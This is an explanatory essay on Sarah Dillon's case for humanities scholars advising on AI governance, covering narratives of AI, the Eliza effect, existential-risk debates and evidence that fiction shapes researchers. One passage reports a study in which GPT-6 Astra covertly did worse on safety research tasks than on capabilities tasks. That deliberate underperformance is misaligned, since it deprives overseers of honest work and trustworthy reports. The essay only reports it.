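# Sarah Dillon's case for a public humanities role in AI governance

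## Who is Sarah Dillon, and what is a public humanities role in AI governance?

Sarah Dillon is Professor of Literature and the Public Humanities at the University of Cambridge. She argues that stories already influence decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), and that almost nobody examines how. She concludes that people trained to study stories should contribute to those decisions, alongside the scientific experts governments already consult.

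The argument depends on a broad sense of the word "story". Dillon and her frequent co-author Claire Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science, used "story" and "narrative" interchangeably in a 2022 lecture at the Oxford Martin School, a research institute of Oxford University. They applied both words to any internally consistent causal account of a system with agents in it, which includes novels, news reports and company publicity. AI governance is also a broad term, covering the laws, standards and institutional decisions that determine how people build and use AI.

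In *Why are stories important for society*, a January 2023 podcast episode from the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, Dillon said that many people already draw on stories when they decide about policy, whether they know it or not. The story might come from a conversation the night before, a television programme or a novel. Yet there was no formal way of checking what they took from these stories, which she called "totally unacceptable with other forms of evidence". Dillon and Craig's *Storylistening* (2022), a commentary in the *Journal of the British Academy*, gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the film *Contagion* (2011) helped Matt Hancock, then the UK's health secretary, see the importance of an early vaccine strategy. The film may well have given him a good idea, but somebody still has to ask which parts of it are a sound guide to a real epidemic, and Dillon and Craig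 want that question to become routine.

### A literary critic at an AI research centre

Dillon came to AI from literary criticism. According to her faculty profile, *Prof. Sarah Dillon*, she studied English at Cambridge, earned a doctorate at Sussex in 2004 and taught contemporary literature at St Andrews before returning to Cambridge in 2014. Her earlier books include one on the palimpsest (a manuscript that a later scribe wrote over) and one on deconstruction, feminism and film. She is also a broadcaster. In 2013 the Arts and Humanities Research Council and BBC Radio 3 selected her as a New Generation Thinker, and from 2016 to 2019 she wrote and presented the Radio 3 documentary series *Literary Pursuits*.

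Her work on AI grew out of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge research centre on the nature and effects of AI. The University of Cambridge established CFI with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust and appointed the philosopher Huw Price as director, according to *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, published by the neighbouring Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It launched in December 2015. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) lists Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley as partners, along with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. CFI's founders spoke of bringing together computer scientists, philosophers, social scientists "and others", with literary critics falling under "others".

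In 2017 Dillon became co-leader of CFI's AI Narratives project. The Cambridge Faculty of English's *Dr Sarah Dillon to join Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* describes a three-year collaboration with the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, on how people portray AI and what effects those portrayals may have. A Royal Society report followed in 2018. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Dillon was seconded to the centre from October 2018 to September 2019 to direct its AI: Narratives and Justice programme. The programme concerned the cultural contexts in which people perceive and develop AI, and their consequences for diversity and social justice, according to CogX's speaker biography *Dr Sarah Dillon*. She and her colleague Kanta Dihal also won a Templeton World Charity Foundation grant for a sister project on AI narratives around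 the world, as the faculty announced in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Two books came out of these years. *AI Narratives* (2020), which Dillon edited with Dihal and Stephen Cave, is a history of imaginative thinking about intelligent machines. It begins with Homer and includes the legend that the medieval scholar Albertus Magnus built an android. *Storylistening* (2021), which she wrote with Craig, proposes a method for gathering evidence from stories. Craig, who trained as a geophysicist, had worked in government, both running the Office for Science and serving in the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit. Dillon is now working on books about Alan Turing and literature.

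### From the lone intellectual to routine advice

"Public humanities" means humanities scholarship done with and for people and institutions outside the university. Radio programmes about books are a familiar form. Dillon emphasises a less familiar one, work with the bodies that inform government decisions. Her emphasis comes from how she understands public reasoning, the process by which governments, experts and citizens weigh evidence and argue about collective decisions.

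In *Public criticism* (2022), an essay for the journal *Textual Practice*, Dillon compares two accounts of public reasoning. For the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, it is private people reasoning together in opposition to the authorities. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, uses the term for the practices and instruments through which modern governments "claim legitimacy" in a time of limitless risks. Habermas's model places the critic outside the state, whereas on Jasanoff's much of the reasoning happens inside ministries and committees, so a critic who hopes to affect it must gain access to them.

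Historically, humanities scholars have gained a public role through personal eminence. Dillon and Craig want to replace this "embedded notion of the lone public intellectual" with a more dependable arrangement, in which advisory bodies routinely include humanities research as they now include science. The two examples they emphasise are SAGE, the committee that advises the UK government in emergencies, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A review of the IPCC's 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C found no humanities scholar among 269 chapter authors, though the count includes some people more than once and the disciplinary labels are open to interpretation. Neither body deals with AI. The proposal concerns expert advice in general, and Dillon and Craig apply it to several fields, including AI.

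A famous critic can rely on reputation, but a humanities scholar who is routinely included on committees has to show why a minister should believe the advice. Dillon and Craig concede that the humanities have no single method comparable to the randomised controlled trial. They point instead to safeguards that the humanities share with the sciences, such as literature reviews, close attention to the object of study, peer review and the slow accumulation of tested knowledge. In the Oxford lecture, Dillon added that trust in both the humanities and the sciences rests on systems rather than on individuals. This reliance on systems distinguishes the new model from the old one, which relied on the critic's reputation.

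Dillon defines the public humanities role using categories from Roger Pielke Jr's *The Honest Broker* (2007), which sorts scientists by the part they play in public life. Pure scientists pursue research without regard to its use. Science arbiters answer factual questions from decision-makers. Issue advocates press for a particular outcome, while honest brokers clarify the available choices, and sometimes add to them, without recommending one. Pielke also warns of stealth advocates, who hide a preference behind a show of neutrality. Dillon observes that literary scholars have mostly been pure academics or issue advocates, and she wants some of them to serve as arbiters and brokers.

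Suppose a ministry is deciding whether software should rank claims for welfare payments. An issue advocate from an English department might campaign against the plan. An arbiter would wait for a question, perhaps about which stories claimants already tell each other about automated decisions, and answer it from research. A broker might search fiction and testimony for options the officials had not considered, such as different ways of dividing authority between clerk and machine, and present them alongside the existing ones. Craig sketched a similar example in Oxford, suggesting that stories could prompt better questions about AI in welfare and in crime prediction. Pielke's scheme has critics, as Dillon acknowledges in a note, and Jasanoff is one of them.

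### Independence and complicity

Many humanities scholars would decline a seat on that committee on principle. In an old and serious tradition, criticism is valuable to the public because it opposes power. Dillon cites the Marxist critic Terry Eagleton, who described criticism as "a struggle against the absolutist state", and Michel Foucault, for whom the critical attitude expresses, in Rita Felski's paraphrase, a desire "not to be governed quite so much". In 2020 the literary scholar Caren Irr summed up a current version of this view, in which ideology critique remains the main contribution of humanities intellectuals to emancipation and the planet's survival. Ideology critique exposes the interests and assumptions that a text or institution presents as natural.

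One can build a strong case from these premises. The ministry chooses the question, decides what to do with the answer, and can later cite the consultation as proof of an open mind. Jasanoff's definition makes room for critics inside government, but it also strengthens this worry. If public reasoning is how governments claim legitimacy, anyone who contributes to the reasoning helps them claim it. In AI the same worry extends to companies, which recruit from the centres that study them. Google DeepMind appointed Henry Shevlin, an associate director of CFI, to a new post of "Philosopher" from May 2026, according to *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* in the student newspaper Varsity. The appointment shows how close these centres are to the companies they study, though it is not evidence that anyone's judgement has suffered.

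Charles Godfray, the school's director, raised the objection with Dillon at the Oxford lecture. He told her that some of his colleagues in the humanities and social sciences felt very uncomfortable about policy work because it might undermine their independence as critics. She answered that nobody had to give up the existing roles. Some scholars will prefer opposition and others advice, and one person may do both at different points in a career. She did not think advisory work compromised academic independence. She said it did call into question some of the stories humanities scholars tell about the value of their work, and that "maybe that's no bad thing".

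In her written reply, Dillon agrees that independence is necessary, as is explicit opposition at times to the state or to universities themselves, but she argues that the humanities can offer more than this. A scholar who works with an institution can still criticise it, and may come to see that some of the assumptions behind the criticism were wrong. Dillon and Craig name government and industry as institutions that may need humanities critique as well as humanities knowledge. Scholars who rule out in advance the possibility that "not all engagement might be complicity" keep the best of what they have out of public reasoning.

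This is enough to answer the claim that all engagement is complicity. It does not answer a weaker claim, which seems more plausible, that engagement tends to soften criticism because advisers depend on being asked back. That is a factual question, and neither Dillon's essay nor her commentary gives an example of a humanities adviser who attacked a host institution's policy and kept the position. A few such examples would support her case more than the argument from principle does.

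Dillon openly acknowledges that being an honest broker also has drawbacks. Honest brokers must serve the public good whether or not they share the politics of those in power, and do their research in "more politically neutral ways". Scholars could declare their personal values instead, but opponents can then easily dismiss the work. Her preferred remedy is collaboration and synthesis, in which researchers of different political leanings pool what a field knows, much as the Cochrane network does for medicine. She told the Oxford audience that scholars who had to leave out the recommendation might produce interestingly different work, though for someone who holds the position Irr describes, the recommendation was the purpose of the work.

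Scholars probably stay away for practical reasons as well as principled ones. In *Plural, Innovative and Novel Evidence (PINE) in Debate and Action*, Dillon, Craig and the Bristol academic Alex Tasker write that academics still have weak incentives to engage with government and that rewards for risky interdisciplinary work are changing slowly, if at all.

### The case in public

Dillon's first prominent statement on AI for a general audience came on 27 December 2017, in a special edition of Radio 4's *Today* programme. CFI's summary, *BBC Radio 4 The Today Programme* (2017), records that she countered media sensationalism and urged people to analyse and diversify popular stories about AI, so that the technology might lead to a future "we all want". A policy audience followed soon after. In *Dr Sarah Dillon to Chair Expert Group on Narratives of Artificial Intelligence*, the Cambridge Faculty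 of English announced that she would lead a discussion of under-represented AI narratives at the World Government Summit in Dubai, part of a forum meant to produce recommendations for a global strategy on AI governance.

By the time of the Oxford lecture, which OxTalks (2022) lists for 8 June 2022, the emphasis had moved from the supply of stories to their use as evidence. Dillon took AI as her first case. She suggested that stories about alien minds could widen people's idea of what intelligence is and shift the debate from human-shaped machines to automated systems spread across society. Godfray then asked Craig for an example of how the method would work in decision-making, and said she could invent one. Craig chose AI and employment. She said existing stories about distributed decision-making, from science fiction and from people whose jobs were at risk, might reveal new ways of organising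 labour or new forms of company. Her answer was sensible but conjectural. Dillon remarked that she and Craig had expected to spend a year or more persuading people of the theory, but audiences wanted to know almost at once how it would work in practice.

Dillon appeared with the anthropologist Manvir Singh on the January 2023 podcast, a joint production of Cambridge's Bennett Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse. Singh spoke about the power of stories to persuade and to distinguish right from wrong. Dillon accepted this but asked what impression of AI the mainstream media give the public as a whole, and how that impression might affect the public's reception of new AI technologies. She said it was a waste to confine expertise in narrative to fiction.

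Since then her talks have been about the general method. She and Craig presented it at Mansfield College, Oxford, on 17 May 2024 (OxTalks, 2024). On 17 February 2026 she joined a panel at the London School of Economics (Cambridge Faculty of English, *Prof Sarah Dillon speaker at LSE Narratives in Policy-making event*, 2026). The school's account, *Narratives in policy-making* (2026), says she asked whether stories are evidence in their own right, but it does not mention AI. The article behind her appearance, *From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence* (2026), which she wrote with Craig and Tasker, takes its practical examples from nuclear policy and the future uses of space. Dillon seems to have given no public talk and written no general essay mainly about AI governance from 2024 to 2026.

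Dillon has continued to work on AI in her academic research. A Leverhulme fellowship in 2024–25 supported research that uses the literary origins of AI science to put the current hype about AI in historical context, as the faculty explains in *Sarah Dillon awarded Leverhulme Research Fellowship*. Her profile lists a co-authored article on the language of ChatGPT for August 2026 and mentions a doctoral student who is applying the storylistening framework to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The student aims to complement existing research on AI strategy.

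## What is wrong with the Terminator story, and how does the criticism fit with work on existential risk?

Dillon and her colleagues set out their criticisms of popular AI stories most fully in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists its seven authors as Claire Craig, Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, Dillon, Jess Montgomery, Beth Singler and Lindsay Taylor. Over the year from May 2017, more than 150 experts, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers, took part in four workshops, some in Cambridge and some in London, and the report summarises what they said. It covers the English-speaking West, and Britain in particular. It was not intended as a systematic review of the research, so its claims are the considered opinions of well-informed people, mostly qualified with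 "may" or "can".

They use "AI narratives" to mean any portrayal, fictional or not, of a machine to which people ascribe intelligence. The term includes advertisements for voice assistants and stock photographs of robots beside news stories. They find three faults in the most common portrayals: the machines have humanoid bodies, the futures are utopian or dystopian, and both the storytellers and their characters come from a narrow range of people.

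The killer robot of the Terminator films, which began in 1984, is the standard example. It has an exaggeratedly muscular male body, and in 2018 it was the picture the British news media used most often for articles about AI safety. Japan's equivalent is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat, so audiences evidently do not need AI to be portrayed as a killer in human shape.

AI in fiction is often humanoid because people take humans as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs, and because films need actors. But some well-known stories have AI that isn't humanoid. In E.M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, humanity depends on a single system spread throughout its world, and in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent machines called Minds run a whole society.

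Extreme hopes and fears about AI tend to come in pairs. A machine that frees people from work may also make them obsolete. To illustrate the hopes, the report quotes a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history". In the next sentence, they warned that it might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. The report leaves that sentence out, and so presents a largely cautionary article as an example of optimism.

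### From a bad story to a bad decision

One of the four kinds of harm the Royal Society report describes is hype followed by collapse. Utopian stories raise expectations that the technology cannot yet meet, and developers raise them further by promising more. When the products disappoint, the public loses confidence in the technology and in the people who promoted it. The historical parallel is nuclear power. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US atomic agency, promised energy "too cheap to meter", and decades later people still cited this as a typical inflated claim.

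Frightening stories can misdirect debate. People who picture AI as a hostile android may neglect the robustness of digital infrastructure, the loss of privacy, or the biased and inaccurate decisions that machine learning can produce. These issues are also harder to turn into a gripping story. In debates about work, people who imagine a robot replacing a worker may likewise overlook new forms of business that change the job itself.

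The stories can lead to bad regulation if policymakers believe them or respond to a public that does. An over-hopeful government leaves an industry alone. The industry may then grow slowly for lack of supportive rules, or quickly in a direction that conflicts with social values. A frightened government may stifle useful products or spend time regulating something that doesn't need it. Exciting stories can also distort research funding by drawing money to the fields they feature and away from less prominent ones.

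All of this is plausible, and the workshop on earlier technologies supplied parallels for some of the steps, but nobody had measured them for AI. The argument also depends on whether the report is right to call the fears "false", since a fear misdirects debate only if it is false or badly out of proportion. Literary analysis alone cannot establish that, because someone has to judge how likely the feared event is.

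A few stories dominate partly for social reasons. Women and people of colour have less access to training, platforms and money, and few influential stories address them as an audience. For economic reasons, studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, and news outlets that depend on advertising and have tight deadlines reuse familiar, alarming images. The literary reason is that conflict holds attention, while a story about a perfect world is dull. This last pressure is probably the hardest to remove, since a more diverse group of writers would still need conflict.

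The seven authors reject attempts to control public narratives, which they call "neither achievable nor desirable". They recommend being open about uncertainty, creating spaces for public dialogue and widening the range of stories. Dillon and Craig later used the term narrative deficits for the gaps left by missing stories. The seven authors also accept that a researcher might use the Terminator as a familiar way into a talk about real AI. The news release, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), was less neutral and called for more diverse portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That is a promoter's aim. A story that lowered confidence in a dangerous product might serve the public better, but it would work against that aim.

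### Gender and power

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a man who is not an expert has to judge whether a female robot, Ava, has human-like intelligence. According to the Royal Society report, he was chosen because he would find her sexually attractive, so the test of her mind depends on her appeal to a man.

All seven authors endorsed that reading. Dillon pursued the subject alone in *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* (2020). The Eliza effect is people's tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is there. It is named after ELIZA, a program for typed conversation that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, writing in 1995, thought that researchers produced the effect inadvertently by describing their programs loosely. Dillon disagrees. Hofstadter himself admits that AI researchers want to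 brag, leave their claims ambiguous and benefit when readers interpret them too generously, and Dillon considers this deliberate hype.

She then examines the program's name, which Weizenbaum took from Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* (1913) whom a professor of phonetics trains to pass as a lady. He chose it because users could teach his program to speak better too. But Shaw's play is about a woman who objects when a man treats her as a thing he has made, and Weizenbaum ignored that. In his sample conversation, the program becomes DOCTOR, a male authority, and the user is an unhappy woman whose boyfriend made her come to see it. His best-known example of someone taken in by the program is his secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. In Dillon's reading, the weaker position is always female. She sees the same pattern in how companies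 gave assistants such as Alexa and Siri female names and voices, while digital advisers on law, finance or medicine tend to be male.

Dillon's evidence for the gendered pattern is stronger than her evidence for intent. Researchers may benefit from an illusion they didn't set out to create, and Weizenbaum was dismayed at how readily people believed in ELIZA. Her essay is about exaggeration that makes a product look better, whereas the Terminator is a threat. Both subjects raise the question of who benefits when people see a machine as a person. For the Eliza effect, her answer is scientists seeking funding and companies selling products.

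*An introduction to the history of AI* (2023), which Dillon wrote with five colleagues, applies a similar question to the whole field. It opens the collection *Histories of Artificial Intelligence: A Genealogy of Power*, whose themes are the hidden human labour behind AI systems, the ways these systems shape users' behaviour, the gap between their marketing and what they do, and the narrow definitions of intelligence that discount other people's knowledge. The six authors place AI in a history of management that goes back to the 1500s, and describe AI as a means to consolidate power. One of their cases is a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy that the government of Salta, Argentina, worked on with Microsoft in the 2010s. If they are right, stories about machines that escape their owners have a further fault, because such stories draw attention away from the owners.

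The Royal Society report goes further and suggests that the fear of domination by AI might reflect a history in which some groups claimed superior intellect to justify ruling others. That may well explain why the fear comes so easily to Western audiences, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken.

### The neighbours who study extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many researchers who study such risks worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, and about people losing control of it. Some critics of AI speculation dismiss the subject. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) calls Nick Bostrom's superintelligence a mere assumption and argues that existential-risk studies fuse fantasy with the technology industry's aspirations.

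Dillon's work on AI stories does not argue that superintelligence is impossible. The 2018 report never mentions superintelligence by name, and comes closest in a passing doubt about whether human-like AI is "ever possible at all". Her 2020 essay and the 2023 introduction are about power in existing technology.

She also worked alongside people who take the risk seriously. According to the University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-founded CFI and was the founding executive director of its sister centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of the two centres whose subjects include how AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society". Dillon, Russell and Huw Price, CFI's first director, all spoke at the third narratives workshop.

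Cave belongs to both camps. Soon after the narratives report came out, he and Ó hÉigeartaigh published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), in which they call it a mistake to treat immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias as unconnected with the longer-term risks of superhuman AI. One reason they give is that decisions made now can limit people's options later.

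Work on existential risk also shares the criticism of science fiction. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a chapter in an anthology on global risk, finds that fictional AI misleads because writers have to entertain, because stories are easier to follow when the machine has a body, and because the most popular works represent few perspectives. Avin adds that almost nobody holds novelists or scriptwriters accountable for misleading pictures of the future, a fault the 2018 report does not list. The chapter uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe a debate that focuses only on utopia and dystopia.

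Yet Avin still counts superintelligence among the possible futures. A system whose goals conflict with humanity's interests might pursue them so relentlessly that the Earth became uninhabitable. Avin therefore takes the danger seriously while rejecting the Terminator as a guide to it. Avin also criticises experts, who often predict poorly even when their arguments are good. Avin puts more hope in workshops, scenarios and role-play, in which groups explore possible futures together, and this preference led to a role-play exercise called Intelligence Rising. The Royal Society report likewise recommends a range of credible scenarios for public discussion, so both approaches involve thinking about several possible futures in some detail.

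They differ over what deserves attention now. The charge of distraction is old. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. By that standard, critics who want to set the danger aside have far more to prove than those who want to examine it. Price answers the objection that such reasoning would let any far-fetched catastrophe block anything by arguing that the probabilities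 claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He wants researchers to work on both kinds of risk.

This is a good answer to anyone who would drop the subject. It is less useful to a funder with a fixed budget, who may agree that extinction deserves serious attention but still not know how much money to take from work on bias or privacy. Price acknowledges that resources are finite and recommends a joined-up approach, but his principle gives no way to divide them.

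The nuclear case study in the 2018 report gives Price some support. Images of mushroom clouds and the idea of invisible radiation frightened the public, and some workshop participants said this fear had partly helped, because it led people in the field to build safety into their working culture. The report concludes that extreme fear can bring safety concerns into research and regulation early, but it also warns that false fears can cause over-regulation. Judging a frightening story therefore requires some estimate of the danger it describes.

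### How remote are the machines now?

Part of the 2018 criticism concerned timing. The seven authors wrote that fiction, and much non-fiction, focused on a very small part of current research or on things that were "decades if not centuries away". This claim no longer holds up well. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with the company's AI (*Understanding AI*, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which is later than many others expect. Neither the proof nor the estimate amounts to superintelligence, but a government can no longer postpone the discussion on the grounds that superintelligence is centuries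 away.

In the *Genealogy of Power* collection, Rosamund Powell describes a 1972 conference that is another warning against treating harms as remote. AI researchers met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work, then did almost nothing about them. The harms they had predicted gradually arrived, through methods they had not considered.

Governments now discuss superintelligence by name, but the name can mislead. The magazine *Reason* reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban it in September 2026. The bill has not become law. The White House also agreed an Accord on Super Intelligence that September. But the administration uses the phrase for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November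 2026), so its appearance in an official document does not show that anyone had runaway machines in mind.

The objection to humanoid imagery does not depend on dates, and it has held up better. The leading AI models are software, and their most worrying failures do not require a body. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when tasks were framed as safety research, compared with about 16 per cent when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. Someone who learned about AI from *The Terminator* would not know to look for this. The film's theme of a machine that stops serving its makers is closer to this case than its imagery is.

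### Do dramatic fears crowd out present harms?

The distraction charge can be right even if superintelligence is close, because a real danger can still get too much attention, and vivid stories might cause this. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, an arts and humanities scholar said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's books contain wonderful stories that are easy to talk about, but that this does not make them the greatest risk.

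Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between the US and the UK in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on existential risks, one on immediate risks and one on the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

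The existential headlines raised concern about catastrophe, increasing ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about immediate harms was inconsistent. In February, ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms rose by 0.18. In May, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests the headlines distracted them from those harms. However, that result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and the larger June study did not reproduce it. Participants in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

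This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But five headlines are little exposure compared with years of films and news, and the concerns in the 2018 report were at least as much about regulation and funding as about private opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), an overview, also separates the two and treats the effect on regulation and funding as an open question. There seems to have been no later experiment.

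The evidence about institutions is mostly argument and anecdote. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* maintains that attention, resources and regulation increasingly favour hypothetical future systems, while protections for workers and limits on algorithmic surveillance depend on inadequate laws. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are evidence against this. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), even though a bill to ban superintelligence was before Congress. But campaign themes don't show how budgets are spent, and settling the matter would require comparing spending, staffing and committee time from before and after superintelligence became a political subject.

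## What evidence is there that stories shape AI?

Stories could shape AI by influencing the people who build it, the public, or the politicians who regulate it. They could also affect AI systems directly, because companies train those systems on text that includes stories about AI. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Interviews and archives can provide some evidence about researchers, and surveys and experiments can provide some about the public. Testing the direct effect on AI systems requires changing the training text and measuring the result.

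### The people who build AI

As McCarty noted in *AI & SF?* (2022), a post to a digital humanities email list, people had remarked on the link between AI and science fiction for decades. But empirical studies of it were lacking. Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard made a start with *What AI researchers read* (2023), a pilot study in which they interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They used the interviews and existing evidence to identify six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of social futures.

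*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) includes examples of all six. On research focus, someone who worked on network technology said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it hadn't given them their ideas. A specialist in affective computing, which deals with human emotion, said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave. On career choice, Isaac Asimov's robot stories, whose heroine Susan Calvin is a robot psychologist, led one interviewee towards cognitive robotics.

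Shared reading also helps hold the research community together. One of the main AI centres in the UK named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher took this as a sign that she should read them. When researchers talk to the public, they use films such as *The Terminator* as examples, or to introduce an explanation of why real AI is different. For ethical thinking, one interviewee valued Andrei Tarkovsky's films on the question of minds, over and above the philosophical literature, and another said that *Madame Bovary* had helped cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. Science fiction, such as Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, dominated the answers about social futures, but the Bloomsbury group of writers and artists also came up as a model for life after work.

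The interviews suggest that white Anglo-American men wrote most of the stories that matter in the field. Although a shared canon can bring people together, Dillon worries that this one may draw in some newcomers and keep others out. Her worry is reasonable, but the study could not test it because all the interviewees were already in the field.

The twenty interviews show that researchers believe fiction has affected them in these ways, but not how common each kind of influence is. They also rely on people's accounts of their own minds, sometimes given many years afterwards. A child who already loves robots may read Asimov, later study robotics, and as an adult credit Asimov for that choice. Dillon calls for further qualitative and quantitative research to test the six categories, but no larger study seems to have followed, and Dillon's list of publications includes none.

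Dillon also warns against the popular idea that scientists take their inventions from novels. Cases of direct influence are very rare, she writes, and often turn out to be apocryphal or less clear than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke's famous proposal for the communications satellite, for example, appeared in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story. Clarke's fiction did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying to design a space elevator, without success.

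Omar Mubin and colleagues (2019) searched the computing literature for eighteen popular fictional robots and found 121 mentions in 102 papers. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on how science fiction about AI and robots affects society, Pintér (2026) writes that the mentions were more typical of philosophical papers than of technical ones. An engineer might not mention a novel in a technical paper even if it had helped, so the count probably misses some influence. Still, along with the interviews, the count suggests that fiction affects who enters the field and how they talk about it more than it affects the technical work.

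AI safety may be the part of the field where fiction has affected careers most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel about a Harry who reasons like a scientist. The novel is not about AI, but people in the field credit it with a central part in drawing in researchers such as Neel Nanda and Mihály Bárász. In 2014 a group at a reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, looked for questions that would split them in half. One participant recalls that the first one that worked was whether they were there because of that book. Another reader says the Crystal trilogy, which is about an AI, was a major reason they became concerned about AI safety and went on to read Nick Bostrom.

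These accounts have the same weakness as the interviews, and readers the books didn't affect have no reason to come forward. But the accounts are specific, and several people tell much the same story about one book. If they are right, a novel can change a field by changing who works in it, even if it gives no one a technical idea.

### Turing's reading

Dillon's research on Alan Turing relies on documents rather than memories. In July 2026 she published an article on "Pryce's Buoy", Turing's unfinished, six-page handwritten story about a scientist who picks up a young man. Dillon thinks he wrote it in late 1952 or early 1953. According to the University of Cambridge's *Alan Turing's story* (2026), she discovered that Turing had closely copied a section of Angus Wilson's novel *Hemlock and After*, published in July 1952. He kept the order of events, reused some phrasing and adopted Wilson's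 technique of moving between characters' points of view.

This is much firmer evidence of influence than an interview can provide, because anyone can compare the two texts. But it concerns only Turing's fiction. His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation, came out in 1950, two years before Wilson's novel.

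Dillon is writing a book, *Turing's Literature*, that should bear more directly on AI. It offers a new reading of Turing's 1950 paper and relates his work to Samuel Butler and George Bernard Shaw, who both imagined intelligent machines. Dillon also intends the book to show how to study influence rigorously. Turing knew Butler's novel *Erewhon*, since he listed it in the paper's bibliography. It is harder to show that Butler changed Turing's thinking rather than just giving him a reference for something he already believed.

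Like Turing, Herbert Simon was a founder of AI whose reading scholars have studied. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) assembled an archive from Simon's papers at Carnegie Mellon University and argues that literature influenced his life and work. Together, Turing and Simon make it harder to dismiss literature as irrelevant to the origins of AI, though famous men who left large archives may not be typical.

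### The public and politicians

Politicians sometimes act on what they see in films. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager gains access to a military supercomputer and almost starts a world war. Reagan ordered a review of national security, and the first federal directives against malicious hacking followed. Joe Biden reportedly grew concerned about AI after watching a Mission: Impossible film. These anecdotes suggest that a film can lead a president to ask a question, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the policy would have been different without the film.

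There is more research on public opinion. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied attitudes to autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). The polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for them in 2013. According to Pintér, the study tested whether opposition to the weapons depended on how the survey framed them, whether people had science fiction in mind beforehand, how much science fiction they consumed, and whether that fiction was frightening.

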